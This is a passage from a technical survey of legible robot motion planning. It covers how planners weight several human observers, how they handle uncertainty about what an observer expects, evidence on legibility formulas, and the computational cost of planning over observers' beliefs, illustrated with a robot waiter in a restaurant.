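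The planner may also compute a path that the robot's arm can't follow. In one simulation, an industrial arm kept to the computed path at first but missed the second half completely. Faria therefore developed a version that converts each adjustment into changes in the arm's joint angles, and the arm followed the resulting path closely. This path curved less, so it was less exaggerated than the original, but people would have seen the motion that the planner had scored.

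### How later planners weight observers

*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) describes a delivery robot that plans only a short distance ahead and keeps replanning as people move. The robot treats each person nearby as a possible destination and works out how it would normally approach each of them. It then looks for a path whose direction resembles the approach to the person it is delivering to and differs from the approaches to the others.

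The problem definition includes a set of observers, but the formulas for visibility use only the view of the person the robot is going to. In effect, this person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0. The others matter as possible destinations that the robot should not seem to be heading for. Seeming to head for them matters only while the person being served can see the robot, so a misleading turn in front of someone else is not penalized if it happens out of that person's sight.

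Amirian and colleagues tested the planner with 132 online participants, who watched videos of the robot from the viewpoint of the person it was serving or of another person nearby. After each of three clips, which together covered the first three quarters of the path, participants said whom they thought the robot was approaching. The researchers combined the answers into a legibility score from 0 to 1 that gave early clips more weight. The confidence interval for this score was 0.75 to 0.85 with the new planner and 0.5 to 0.6 with an ordinary one (*p* < 0.001). The new planner did better in the first two clips but not in the third (*p* = 0.53).

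The published scores combine the answers from both viewpoints. A planner that considers only the view of the person being served may still help bystanders, since they can tell from a path that clearly avoids them that the robot isn't coming to them. But the combined scores don't show how much of the improvement was in bystanders' answers.

Yammanuru and colleagues let the designer weight each person. If the robot wants to inform all of them, its objective is:

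maximize the sum over all observers of (weight × legibility of the part that this observer sees)

The weights lie between 0 and 1, and earlier moments count more within the part of the path that a person sees. Someone who never sees the robot contributes zero to the sum. Because each score is an average over the time in view, a short, clear glimpse can score as well as a long one. In the 2022 formula of Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, time out of view lowers the score. With several diners, the sum strongly rewards the robot for letting everyone see it at least once, but rewards it less for staying in anyone's view.

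The path-search algorithm departs from this objective by dividing the weighted sum at each point on the path by the number of people who can see the robot there. Suppose two diners each have weight 1 and would each have a legibility score of 0.5 on first seeing the robot. If only one sees it, the result is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. If both see it, the result is 1.0 / 2 = 0.5. The second case would score twice as high under the original objective, but both cases score the same at that point in the search.

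Yammanuru and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly what area each person can see and that these areas don't change. They tested the algorithm in simulation, without human participants. Every test with two observers included an opponent, so none measured how well the method balances informing one person against informing another.

### Does the average neglect people with poor views?

Taylor and colleagues, in the discussion of their 2022 study, object to both obvious ways of combining viewpoints. Summing good and poor views can lead to paths that neglect people with poor views. Giving too much weight to the most restricted view can make things worse for people who see most of the room.

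Maximising an average favours whoever is easiest to inform, so the first part of the objection is right. Suppose one extra metre of detour could raise either a well-placed diner's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or a poorly placed diner's from 0.5 to 0.6. With equal weights, the robot should use that metre to inform the well-placed diner.

But beliefs can't rise above 1, which limits the neglect. If a second metre of detour would raise the well-placed diner's belief only from 0.8 to 0.85, the robot does better by using it to help the other diner. The average is therefore most likely to neglect someone when the robot can make only a small detour. In the restaurant study, personalised paths mainly helped diners with poor views, so the people an average might be expected to neglect may often have more to gain.

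A single path can also give both the highest average time in view and the highest minimum, as in the restaurant study. We can calculate both measures across all five seats from the published figures for each path. For the lower table, the path designed for seat B has the highest average (71%) and the highest minimum (44%). For the upper table, the path designed for seat B there has the highest average and ties with one other path for the highest minimum. The other diners lose little viewing time. The diner in seat C sees 63% of this upper-table path, compared with 70% of the path that suits that seat best. However, time in view isn't the same as understanding, and the study compared only six paths per table.

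The second part of the objection is strongest when the robot can do little for the worst-placed person. In the 2022 formula, a diner's score can't exceed the share of the path that they see. The diner in seat A never sees more than 44% of the path, so their score is at most 0.44, while someone in seat E could score much higher. If seat A has the lowest score on every available path, using the worst-case objective is the same as planning for seat A alone. The robot would then accept any loss for the other diners in exchange for a tiny gain for seat A, as long as none of their scores fell below seat A's.

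To avoid this, the robot could compare each diner's score with the best score it could achieve for them. Suppose the best possible score is 0.30 for seat A and 0.80 for seat E, and a shared path gives them 0.24 and 0.48. Seat A then has 80% of what is possible and seat E only 60%, so the robot should now try to help seat E. Taylor and colleagues' method doesn't include this adjustment. With it, a diner who can learn very little from any path may count as well served while still having no idea where the robot is going. Setting a minimum unadjusted score for each diner would reveal that problem, but wouldn't solve it if no path could meet the minimum.

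### Who should count more

Taylor and colleagues conclude that a robot may have to decide when to prioritize some people. In the workshop paper, they suggest considering only the customers at the table the robot is heading for, since they need to be ready when it arrives. The robot might even avoid the other customers' fields of view. This could allow simpler paths, and people who can't see the robot can't mistake its movements for a sign that their food is coming.

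But a robot can't always avoid being seen, and people it isn't serving may act on what they see. In an example from Faria's thesis, a robot fills glasses for two customers, John and Mary, who are standing close together. It reaches for John's glass in a straight line, which also brings its arm close to Mary. Both think it is their turn and move their glasses to help, and they collide. If the robot had given Mary's understanding a weight of zero, its plan would have scored perfectly as long as John understood it.

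But Mary doesn't need to know as much as John does, only that the robot isn't coming to her. Similarly, suppose there are three tables, and a diner at the first is certain that the robot is going to the second or third but can't tell which. Their belief in the true goal may be only 0.5, so averaging the observers' beliefs would reward the robot for informing them further, even though they already know they can go on eating. For people the robot isn't serving, a more useful score would be one minus their belief that it is coming to their table.

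Faria chose equal weights to avoid favouring uninformative viewpoints, a reason that concerns only how well people can see. How much someone's understanding should count also depends on how serious a mistake would be for them. A customer who moves a glass into the path of the robot's arm risks more than one who looks up from a menu for no reason, even if both see the robot equally well.

The right weights can also change during a single trip. When the waiter is near the kitchen, the person most affected may be someone about to cross its path, who needs to know which way it will turn. Near the table, it may be the diner who has to make room for the plate. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use information about which people matter at each point to decide when to make its intentions clear and when to take the efficient route.

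## Planning for an observer the robot does not know

Suppose seat C is the only occupied seat at the lower table, and the robot waiter is bringing food there. The diner may be a regular, who has learned that the waiter follows the wall when it comes to this table, or a first-time visitor, who expects it to drive straight across the room. The waiter can follow the wall, drive straight, or take a curve between the two. With invented numbers, the diner's belief in the lower table halfway through the trip would be:

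| Route | If the diner is a regular | If the diner is a visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Curve | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Straight | 0.30 | 0.90 |

An ordinary OAMDP can't choose among these routes, because it assumes that the robot knows the observer model.

### Expected interpretability

The robot can instead give each observer model a probability and choose the plan with the highest expected score. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of observer model *m*, and let *U*ₘ(*π*) be the score that policy *π* would earn with an observer of that kind. The objective is then:

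maximize Σₘ *P*(*m*) × *U*ₘ(*π*)

The score can measure legibility, explicability or predictability. If it is the diner's belief in the true goal, and the diner is equally likely to be a regular or a visitor, the expected score is 0.60 for both the wall and the straight line, and 0.55 for the curve.

For an observer who only watches, this is the same formula as the average objective for a crowd, with probabilities in place of weights. The waiter can track one belief for the possible regular and one for the possible visitor, and update both after each step as if both people were there. Since it never learns which one is there, *P*(*m*) stays the same throughout the trip.

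The interactive POMDP leads to the same result. In that model, a robot that doesn't know how the observer perceives and reasons assigns a probability to each possibility. It revises these probabilities only when it sees something more likely under one possibility than another, and a passive observer never does anything that provides such evidence. Miura and Zilberstein don't discuss this case, but the result follows from the update rule they give.

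A planner built for a crowd therefore works unchanged for one unknown person, but the designer must decide how much risk to accept rather than what is fair to several people. The wall route has a 50% chance of informing the diner well and a 50% chance of misleading them. A designer with no usable probabilities could use the worst-case objective, which selects the curve.

Fairness matters again when the robot makes the same trip many times. Suppose 80% of diners are regulars. The wall route then has an expected score of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for the curve and 0.42 for the straight line, so the waiter follows the wall every time. That choice is reasonable for any single evening, but over a year the visitors get all the low scores.

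When the robot is unsure about each of several diners, it can compute the expected average objective from each diner's own probabilities alone, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The expected score of the worst-informed diner also depends on which kinds of diners tend to come together. If two diners are each equally likely to be a regular or a visitor, independently of each other, the expected value of the lower of their two beliefs on the wall route is 0.45. If they are friends who are always both regulars or both visitors, it is 0.60.

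### Averaging scores, not beliefs

Averaging the possible observers' beliefs and then scoring the average is a shortcut that works when the score is the belief itself, but it gives wrong answers for many other scores.

One reward that Miura and Zilberstein mention is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the target is complete certainty in the true goal, this reward can be written as the natural logarithm of the observer's belief in that goal. It is 0 for an observer who is certain and falls steeply as the belief approaches 0. With a regular and a visitor equally likely, the routes score as follows:

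| Route | Average of the two log scores | Log score of the average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | −0.655 | −0.511 |
| Curve | −0.598 | −0.598 |
| Straight | −0.655 | −0.511 |

The correct calculation, in the middle column, favours the curve. The shortcut favours the wall or the straight line because it scores an imaginary diner with a belief of 0.6, when the real diner will have a belief of 0.9 or 0.3. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.69, while an equal rise to 0.9 raises it by only 0.41. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the beliefs first makes risky plans look better than they are whenever the score flattens out as belief rises.

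The distance-based reward has the same problem when there are more than two goals. In the earlier example with three tables, two half-convinced observers who suspect different wrong tables each score −0.71, while the average of their beliefs scores −0.61.

The choice of score therefore also determines how much risk the robot takes. The curve is never the best route if the score is the plain belief, but with the logarithm it is best when the probability of a regular is between about 45% and 55%. The logarithm can also make the robot too cautious, because a plan's expected score is minus infinity if any possible observer would completely rule out the true goal, however unlikely that observer is.

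Averaging the observers' expectations causes a similar error. Suppose the regular thinks the waiter's first turn has probability 0.8 if it is going to the lower table and 0.2 if it is going to the upper one. For the visitor, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.2. If both initially consider the two tables equally likely, then after the turn the regular believes with probability 0.8 that the waiter is going to the lower table, and the visitor with probability 0.2. An observer with the averaged expectations, 0.425 and 0.2, would give the lower table a probability of 0.68, which matches neither observer's belief.

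Averaging expectations is correct when a single observer is unsure how someone will act. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot tries to infer a person's goal by averaging the probability of the person's action over the different ways they might pursue each goal. A diner unsure how the waiter drives could also reason this way, but they wouldn't average over the expectations of other people who might have been in their seat.

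### When the observer reacts

A glance, a step aside or a guess spoken aloud can tell the robot something about who is watching. It can then update its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new *P*(*m*) ∝ *P*(*m*) × probability of this reaction under *m*

Suppose a regular would glance at the wall with probability 0.9 as the waiter leaves the kitchen, and a visitor would do so with probability 0.3. If the diner glances there, the probability that they are a regular rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the wall route has an expected belief of 0.75. If they don't, that probability falls to 0.125, and the straight line has an expected belief of 0.825. The diner glances at the wall 60% of the time, so the robot can expect a belief of 0.78 instead of 0.60 by waiting for this reaction.

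This gives the waiter a reason to pause at the kitchen door just to see where the diner looks, as long as the improvement is worth the delay. An OAMDP can't represent that reason because it doesn't model what the waiter might learn. The observer model is now a hidden part of the state, so the problem becomes a POMDP. It includes the waiter's belief about who the diner is and each possible diner's belief about where the waiter is going.

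An ordinary POMDP is enough if the diner reacts by a fixed rule, such as looking where they expect the robot to appear. An interactive POMDP can also model observers who plan. Miura and Zilberstein call a model of a simple rule-following observer "subintentional" and a model of an observer who reasons about the robot in turn "intentional". The robot would need an intentional model for a diner who moves their chair because they have worked out what the robot is trying to do.

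Some reactions are more informative than others. If the diner says "That must be ours", the robot learns what they currently believe. If someone steps aside, they may have understood where the robot is going, or they may step aside for every robot. A reaction that is about equally probable under every observer model barely changes the probabilities the robot assigns to those models.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals* describes a way to look for informative moments. For each state, the robot calculates how much the person's predicted next action differs between the possible goals. It treats the states with the largest differences as critical decision points, because the person's next action there will reveal the most about their goal. A waiter could similarly look for a movement to which a regular and a visitor would react differently. However, the published method infers the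 person's goal, not how they interpret the robot.

### A test with human learners

No study appears to have had a robot plan its ordinary task behaviour over a distribution of observer models and then had people judge the result. The closest evidence comes from robots that teach people how they make decisions. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) kept a distribution over what a learner might believe and updated it from the learner's answers.

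In one example, a delivery robot's penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for taking a step. The robot first shows the learner a two-step detour around some mud. The learner can conclude that mud carries a penalty, but not how large it is, and may expect the robot to make a four-step detour as well. The next demonstration therefore shows the robot driving through mud when the way around would take four extra steps. The learner then has to predict a new route as a test.

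The robot represents the learner's possible beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle is one way the learner might think the robot values mud, steps and other features. Particles that agree with a demonstration or an answer keep their relative weight. The others lose more weight the further they are from agreeing, but the filter doesn't rule them out immediately. To choose a demonstration, the robot picks several quite different particles and works out what a learner with each of those beliefs would have expected it to do.

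Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the teaching program in an online study with 206 participants. The "open" version showed demonstrations chosen in advance. The "partial" version added test questions and corrections, and the "full" version also gave extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The median number of interactions was the same in all three. Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's routes in new situations, and the researchers measured how much worse the predicted routes were than the robot's own.

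The average shortfall was 0.42 with the open version, 0.29 with the partial version and 0.24 with the full version. The full version's shortfall was 43% smaller than the open version's (*p* = 0.027), while the partial version did not differ reliably from either. Most of the difference came from the harder of the two games. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ between versions (*p* = 0.41), so the ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

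The result supports adapting to the individual, but it doesn't show how much the particle filter contributed, because the full version also gave tests and corrections. These can help people learn even if the program keeps no model of their beliefs. The robot chose its demonstrations only to inform the learner, whereas a waiter has to deliver food at the same time.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same kind of filter without feedback during the lesson. Its program planned a fixed curriculum aimed at the mistakes learners make as a group. The filter could also select demonstrations for one learner's mistakes, but the study didn't use it that way.

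### Inferring what one person knows

An observer model includes what the person can see and what they believed at the start, and some recent systems infer these for a particular person. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024), the robot starts with its own picture of the surroundings, works out which parts a human teammate could see, and uses those parts to predict what the teammate believes. The paper checks these predictions against participants' answers to questions about the scene.

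*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that also does this for people it loses sight of. When a person reappears, the robot estimates the route they took and adds the objects they would have seen along it to its estimate of what they know. A robot waiter could use this to judge whether a detour will make sense to a diner, who will understand why it drives around a spilled drink if they passed the spill on the way to their seat.

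Both methods derive the person's beliefs from the robot's own model of its surroundings, so anything the robot has overlooked is also missing from its estimate of what the person knows. The 2026 system also needs an initial map and a notification whenever someone adds or removes an object. It keeps only one estimate of the person's beliefs, but a robot unsure which way the person had walked would need several. Neither method infers how the person expects a robot with a given goal to move, which is the difference between the regular and the visitor.

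### Learning people's expectations from data

A designer can write a set of observer models by hand, for example by varying *β*, which sets how reliably the observer expects the robot to choose well. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that *β* can also represent the observer's own limits. A low *β* suits an observer who can't tell which of two almost equally good routes is better.

The alternative is to learn the model from people's responses, as *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) does for robot arms. People watch a movement and guess which object the arm is reaching for, and the share of people who choose each object serves as the label for that movement. A neural network learns how strongly each position of the arm suggests a given object. The method adds up these values along the path and turns the totals into probabilities with softmax. Because the network scores one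 object at a time, the method can also handle tables with a different number of objects.

The labels in the experiments came from four existing legibility formulas, including the one by Dragan and Srinivasa and the viewpoint version by Nikolaidis and colleagues, rather than from human guesses. After training on 100,000 simulated movements, the network reproduced these labels with 88% to 100% accuracy on new movements. This shows that the network can represent a range of observer models, but not that any of them describes people well. The network needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which the researchers consider too many for people to label by hand.

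Using the share of guesses as a label would also hide differences between people. If 60% choose the red object, the label is 0.6 whether everyone slightly favours red or 60% are certain of red and 40% are certain of something else. A planner that treated this label as one person's belief would average people's beliefs before scoring them. To learn a distribution of observer models, researchers would have to keep each person's guesses together and look for people who interpret movements in similar ways.

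Zhang and colleagues needed far fewer original examples to learn which actions people find explicable. They tested their method on a robot that builds towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks look alike to people, but the robot can tell them apart, and the heavy ones take more effort to lift. It may therefore stack two light blocks on a heavy one when moving the heavy block would have taken fewer steps, which looks wasteful to someone who doesn't know the weights.

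The researchers wrote and labelled plans for 23 problems by hand, then renamed the blocks in many ways to produce about 15,000 training examples. The robot used the learned model to plan for eight new problems, and 13 people judged videos of the results. They could assign a purpose to 97% of the actions in these plans, compared with 78% in the lowest-cost plans. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the learned model's plans 9.65 and the lowest-cost plans 6.92 (*p* < 0.001).

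In this case, a single learned model worked well for people who hadn't supplied the training labels. But the task was simple, with "building tower" as the only purpose people could assign to an action, and all 13 participants lacked the same piece of information. The result is little evidence that one model would work for observers with conflicting expectations, such as the regular and the visitor.

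### Evidence that standard observer models are wrong

The expected score is useful only if at least one of the observer models is reasonably accurate. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten legibility formulas from six papers with people's guesses. They applied every formula to the same hand-designed movements, whereas researchers usually test a formula on movements it generates, often against a single alternative.

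In the first experiment, 640 people watched a robot arm reach for one of three coloured objects and guessed which one it was reaching for. Each participant saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of one of eight movements. The researchers treated the share of correct guesses for each clip as its true legibility, ranked the clips by it, and compared this ranking with the one each formula produced. Most of the correlations were around 0.5 in size, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The formula with the strongest correlation uses people's guesses as part of its input.

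Some of the formulas correlated negatively with people's guesses. These formulas subtract points for longer paths, while people generally guess better after seeing more of the movement. The same effect may inflate other formulas' correlations, because a formula can correlate positively just by giving longer clips higher scores.

In the second experiment, 102 people saw the first half of two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but eight of the ten formulas do not account for it. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gave the straight movement a higher legibility score, but people guessed correctly more often with the other one. The viewpoint version builds on the same formula and accounts for the angle. It also did worse than most of the other formulas that had positive correlations. The experiment used only two movements, so it is weak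 evidence of how the formulas would rank in general.

Wallkötter and colleagues left the formulas' settings at their published values. Tuning might have improved the results, but a designer would probably start with the published values. The formula they recommend overall measures the angle between the robot hand's direction of motion and the direction to the object. This fits Taylor's 2024 thesis, which concludes that a robot's heading and apparent gaze matter strongly when people watch it navigate. The observer model in Taylor and colleagues' restaurant study used the robot's position but not its heading.

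Standard models may also weight the parts of a path wrongly. Many legibility formulas give early moments more weight, but when Taylor analysed the restaurant data for her thesis, she found that later moments affected people's understanding more, even when the early part of the path wasn't ambiguous. She concluded that a formula for generating legible paths doesn't describe how people come to understand them, and developed a separate model of understanding.

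She then tested the timing with 32 people and a real Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, which moved between six goals. In some layouts, the robot first had to pass through an area where it was hard to show which goal it was heading for. There, people were confident in the right goal for longer when the path was planned to become legible after this area than when it was planned to be legible from the start. This was true whether or not participants also had a distracting task.

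The finding applies to layouts with an ambiguous area near the start, where an early curve may point people towards the wrong goal. It doesn't mean that robots should always wait to reveal their goals. Taylor also concluded that people consider only some of the possible goals at each point, so she recommends that in an ambiguous area the robot concentrate on not suggesting a wrong goal. The usual softmax observer compares all the goals at every step, so it can't represent someone who hasn't yet considered the right one.

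A distribution over observer models doesn't correct an error that all of them share. If the models of the regular and the visitor both leave out which way the waiter is facing, changing their probabilities won't stop the waiter from making a confusing sharp turn. The robot may notice the problem if the diner reacts in a way to which every model assigned a low probability. Lee and colleagues' filter has a safeguard of this kind, which resets the particles when an answer conflicts too strongly with all of them. A robot could also keep a fallback observer model for people who fit none of the others, just as an observer keeps the random-agent hypothesis for the robot.

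With a passive observer, the robot gets no such warning. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* notes that a robot with a copy of the observer's model can plan legibly without further outside input, but that people may still find the plans illegible if the robot's model of the task differs too much from theirs. The waiter could then confuse one diner after another while its calculations still gave every trip a high score.

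## What it costs to compute such plans

Even with an accurate observer model, the robot must find a good plan in a reasonable time. Standard algorithms solve an ordinary MDP in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but Miura and Zilberstein prove that planning for an observer's belief is much harder in the worst case.

### Using a belief as a memory

Their proofs concern observers who update by Bayes' rule. For these observers, deciding whether any policy can earn an expected reward of at least *K* within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem.

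The question is in PSPACE because the possible outcomes of a policy form a tree, and a computer can work through this tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. This argument works only if the number of steps is not enormous compared with the rest of the problem and calculating the reward doesn't take too much memory.

Miura and Zilberstein show that the question is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning a logic game into a planning problem. In the game, the robot sets some of a formula's true-or-false variables, coin tosses set the others, and the robot has to make the formula true whatever the coins show. Suppose the formula is "*x* and *y* differ". If a coin sets *x* first, the robot can always win by giving *y* the opposite value, but if the robot has to set *x* before a coin sets *y*, it loses half the time.

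The robot's position shows only the latest variable's value, while the observer's belief records the values of all the variables so far. The observer considers one type for each variable, and a robot of that type cannot set the variable to false. If the variable is set to false, the observer's belief in that type therefore drops to zero and stays there. If it is set to true, the belief stays above zero. After the last variable, the robot receives a reward of 1 if the recorded values make the formula true. A policy with an expected reward of 1 therefore exists exactly when the robot can always win the game.

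This construction shows that a fast algorithm for every OAMDP would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. But it requires more types than there are variables and a reward that no designer would choose, so it doesn't show that a waiter with two possible tables faces such a hard problem.

A second proof removes chance and allows only stationary policies. Deciding whether such a policy can reach a given value is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof again uses a formula, but now the robot sets a variable separately each time it appears, so it could make *x* true in one place and false in another. The belief records each choice, and the robot earns its reward only if the choices agree. In an ordinary MDP, the reward for a step can't depend on whether that step agrees with a choice the robot made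 elsewhere.

Lepers and colleagues show that planning for an observer with a partial view is also PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as before because any OAMDP with this kind of observer can be rewritten as a PO-OAMDP, and it stays in PSPACE because the argument about working through a tree still applies. Having several known observers doesn't change the class either, since the computer only has to store a few more beliefs on each branch, but this is derived from the same argument and is not a published theorem. The class describes only the worst case, and problems in the same class can take very different amounts of time in practice.

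The interactive POMDP is even harder to solve. Miura and Zilberstein cite an estimate that its difficulty grows doubly exponentially with problem size, which is one reason they prefer the simpler model.

### Searching forward from the start

In 2021, Miura and Zilberstein tried two general search algorithms on their mazes, block-stacking tasks and crosswalks. Both algorithms start from the robot's initial state and explore what could happen next, so they can calculate the observer's belief along each path as they go.

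The first algorithm, AO*, repeatedly extends the most promising partial plan until it covers every possible outcome. AO* finds the best plan if its estimates of the remaining reward are never too low, and these estimates also let it skip poor options. Miura and Zilberstein found it hard to construct such estimates for belief rewards, so they ran AO* without any.

With a limit of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO* failed on the legibility maze and on the crosswalk problem in which the car shows that it has detected the pedestrian. It did better on block stacking, where it could discard much of the search space.

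The second algorithm, UCT, simulates many trips and gradually concentrates on the better actions. At each point in a simulated trip, it takes the action with the highest value of:

*Q* + *C* × √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the action so far, *N* is the number of times the simulations have reached this point, and *n* is the number of times they have tried this action there. The second term is large for actions that UCT has rarely tried, and *C* sets how strongly UCT favors them. When a simulation reaches a new point, UCT estimates that point's value by following the ordinary optimal policy from there.

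Miura and Zilberstein ran UCT with up to 100,000 simulations per problem. It improved on the ordinary policy in every problem except the explicability maze, where that policy was already optimal. With enough simulations UCT would find the best plan, but after a fixed number there is no guarantee of how close its plan is to the best one.

Planning further ahead usually made the problems harder. Exceptions included a crosswalk problem in which the car has to show that it is heading for a distant crossing rather than a near one. The car could change the pedestrian's belief enough in the first few steps, so later steps added little difficulty. The reported times exclude the time needed to first solve an MDP for each type.

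### Dividing the belief into a grid

Another approach is to calculate values for only a finite set of beliefs and estimate the rest by interpolation. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes these grid methods for POMDPs. They calculate the value of each belief in the set by repeatedly looking one step ahead. If the grid has points at 0.60 and 0.65, for example, the estimated value at 0.62 is a weighted average of the values at those two points.

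Miura and colleagues adapted this idea to OAMDPs in 2024. Their first algorithm, Grid-VI, puts the observer's belief on a regular grid and updates the whole grid. The second, Grid-RTDP, uses the same grid but concentrates on states that heuristics suggest are promising. Both have theoretical guarantees. Grid-RTDP is an "anytime" algorithm, so a robot can stop it early and use the best plan found so far. Miura and colleagues report that, when stopped early, it performs comparably to an existing method without guarantees.

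Not all grid-based algorithms offer such guarantees. *B³RTDP* (2022) describes an older POMDP algorithm, RTDP-Bel, which also divides beliefs into cells and simulates trips. Users can stop RTDP-Bel at any time, but they cannot reliably tell whether its values have converged.

The weakness of a grid is that the number of points grows quickly with the number of types. In steps of 0.05, a belief over two types needs 21 points, one over three types needs 231, and one over five types needs 10,626. Bonet, in *An ε-Optimal Grid-Based Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, reports similar growth for POMDPs, where the amount of computation is exponential in the dimension of the state space. Partial views make this much worse, because the observer's belief then covers positions as well as goals. With 100 tiles and two tables, the belief consists of 200 probabilities, and a full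 grid in steps of 0.05 would have about 10²⁸ points.

### Why neighbouring beliefs can have very different values

POMDP algorithms can usually avoid this by drawing conclusions about many beliefs from a few. Many of the best algorithms rely on the value being a convex function of the belief, made of flat pieces, as Fehr, Buffet and colleagues explain in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions*. Convexity means that knowing the values at two beliefs limits the values between them. For example, the value at a belief of 0.5 can't be higher than the average of the values at 0.4 and 0.6.

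An OAMDP doesn't have this property, and its values can even jump. Suppose two diners are each 99% sure that the waiter is going to the upper table. The first gives the remaining 1% to the lower table, and the second gives it to a third table by the window. The waiter then drives through the spot where a robot bound for the upper table would have stopped. The first diner is now certain that it is going to the lower table, and the second is certain that it is going to the window table.

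If these were a POMDP robot's own beliefs, it would expect such a surprise only 1% of the time, so the difference would hardly affect the value of its plan. In the OAMDP, however, the waiter can drive through at any time. Even if the diners are 99.99% sure, which makes their starting beliefs almost identical, the two outcomes differ just as much.

Lepers and colleagues therefore store values separately for each exact combination of state and belief. They use heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value. HSVI simulates runs, choosing the action with the best upper bound at each step. It then follows the outcome where the gap between the bounds most needs reducing, and tightens the bounds along the way. It stops when the gap for the starting state and belief is small enough. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.001 for this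 gap and a time limit of one hour.

The algorithm can't transfer what it learns to neighbouring beliefs, so each new belief starts with the initial bounds, which therefore need to be good. The simplest bounds assume that the robot gets the worst or the best possible reward forever. Suppose the waiter is 15 moves from its goal, each move carries a penalty of 0.01 points, and the observer's doubt adds a penalty of up to 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the simplest bounds are −101 and 0. A robot that just drives to its goal loses at most about 14.1 points, and about 0.14 if the observer has no doubt, which gives tighter bounds of −14.1 and −0.14. Bounds of this second kind generally gave better results after the same running time, especially for legibility and explicability, though not at every point in every run.

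HSVI converged much faster for predictability than for the other two properties. Lepers and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the predictability maze consisted mostly of corridors, which left fewer routes to consider. For legibility, the remaining penalties are tiny once the observer is nearly certain of the goal, so wandering scores almost as well as finishing the trip. The legibility tests therefore also penalize each move.

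### Scoring each step on its own

The policy-legible MDP, which Faria proposes in his thesis, avoids tracking the belief at all. It rewards each action according to how much better that action suits the true goal than the other goals. For true goal *g*, the reward for action *a* in state *s* is:

exp(*βQ*_*g*(*s*, *a*)) / sum of exp(*βQ*_*m*(*s*, *a*)) over all goals *m*

The reward depends only on the current state and action, so this is an ordinary MDP. The robot solves one MDP for each goal to get the *Q* values, and then one more for the legible policy.

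Faria compared the policy-legible MDP with an earlier belief-based model by Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein in simulated mazes. He varied the number of goals from 3 to 10 and the number of states from 40 to 5,625, and gave each method two hours per problem. The policy-legible MDP solved every problem. The belief-based method failed on 4% to 13% of the problems in mazes with up to 100 states, and on about 40% to 60% in most of the others.

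When the number of goals varied, each method's plans scored slightly higher on its own measure of legibility, but the differences were not significant. This comparison leaves out the problems that the belief-based method couldn't solve. Faria also removed the slowest of the remaining results to get equal numbers. The two methods may therefore differ more on hard problems, where planning with a full belief might be most useful.

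The formula also rewards the robot for being near its goal. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, *β* is 1, and the waiter stands in a corridor, one step from the right table and seven from the wrong one. If it stands still for a moment, its reward is 0.998, close to the maximum. This would not change the usual softmax observer's belief, because standing still is an equally poor choice for both tables. Faria's formula may be closer to how some people reason, since participants in the restaurant study mentioned distance from the tables as one of their cues.

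Faria also tested the plans on a computer program that infers goals from examples. When the examples were unconnected states and actions, the program needed 5 from the legible policy to identify the goal in 80% of trials, and 7 from an ordinary optimal policy. When the program was given complete trips, which are closer to what a diner sees, the results for the two policies did not differ significantly. But in a study with 150 people, the legible policy made the robot's goal easier to infer.

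*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) uses the policy-legible MDP for teams, citing its speed. A newer alternative learns a legible policy directly from experience, but it assumes that every agent in the team behaves legibly.

### Choosing among ready-made plans

If each action has only one possible outcome, a robot can also use an existing planning program to generate many plans, then choose the clearest. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Michele Persiani and Thomas Hellström, the program produces 50, 100 or 200 different plans that reach the goal. For each plan, the method calculates what the observer would believe after every step, averages the resulting legibility scores, and subtracts a penalty for length.

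The method estimates the observer's belief in a goal by comparing the cost of the best plan for that goal with the cost of the best plan that also contains the actions seen so far. If the two costs are equal, those actions fit the goal perfectly. These comparisons require many extra runs of the planner. Checking 200 plans of 17 steps against four possible goals could take 13,600 comparisons, although plans that begin in the same way can share some of them.

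Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning tasks, with ten problems for each. These are the averages when length carried no penalty:

| Plans considered | Legibility relative to the optimal plan | Length relative to the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| 200 | 1.54 | 2.09 |

Choosing from 200 plans instead of 100 improved legibility only a little but made the chosen plans much longer. Some contained loops of actions that only made the goal clearer. In a package transport task, the most legible plans scored 3.08 times as high on legibility as the optimal ones but were 3.21 times as long. With a small penalty for length, these ratios fell to 1.43 for legibility and 1.17 for length. A penalty ten times larger removed nearly all of the gain in legibility.

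### More people watching

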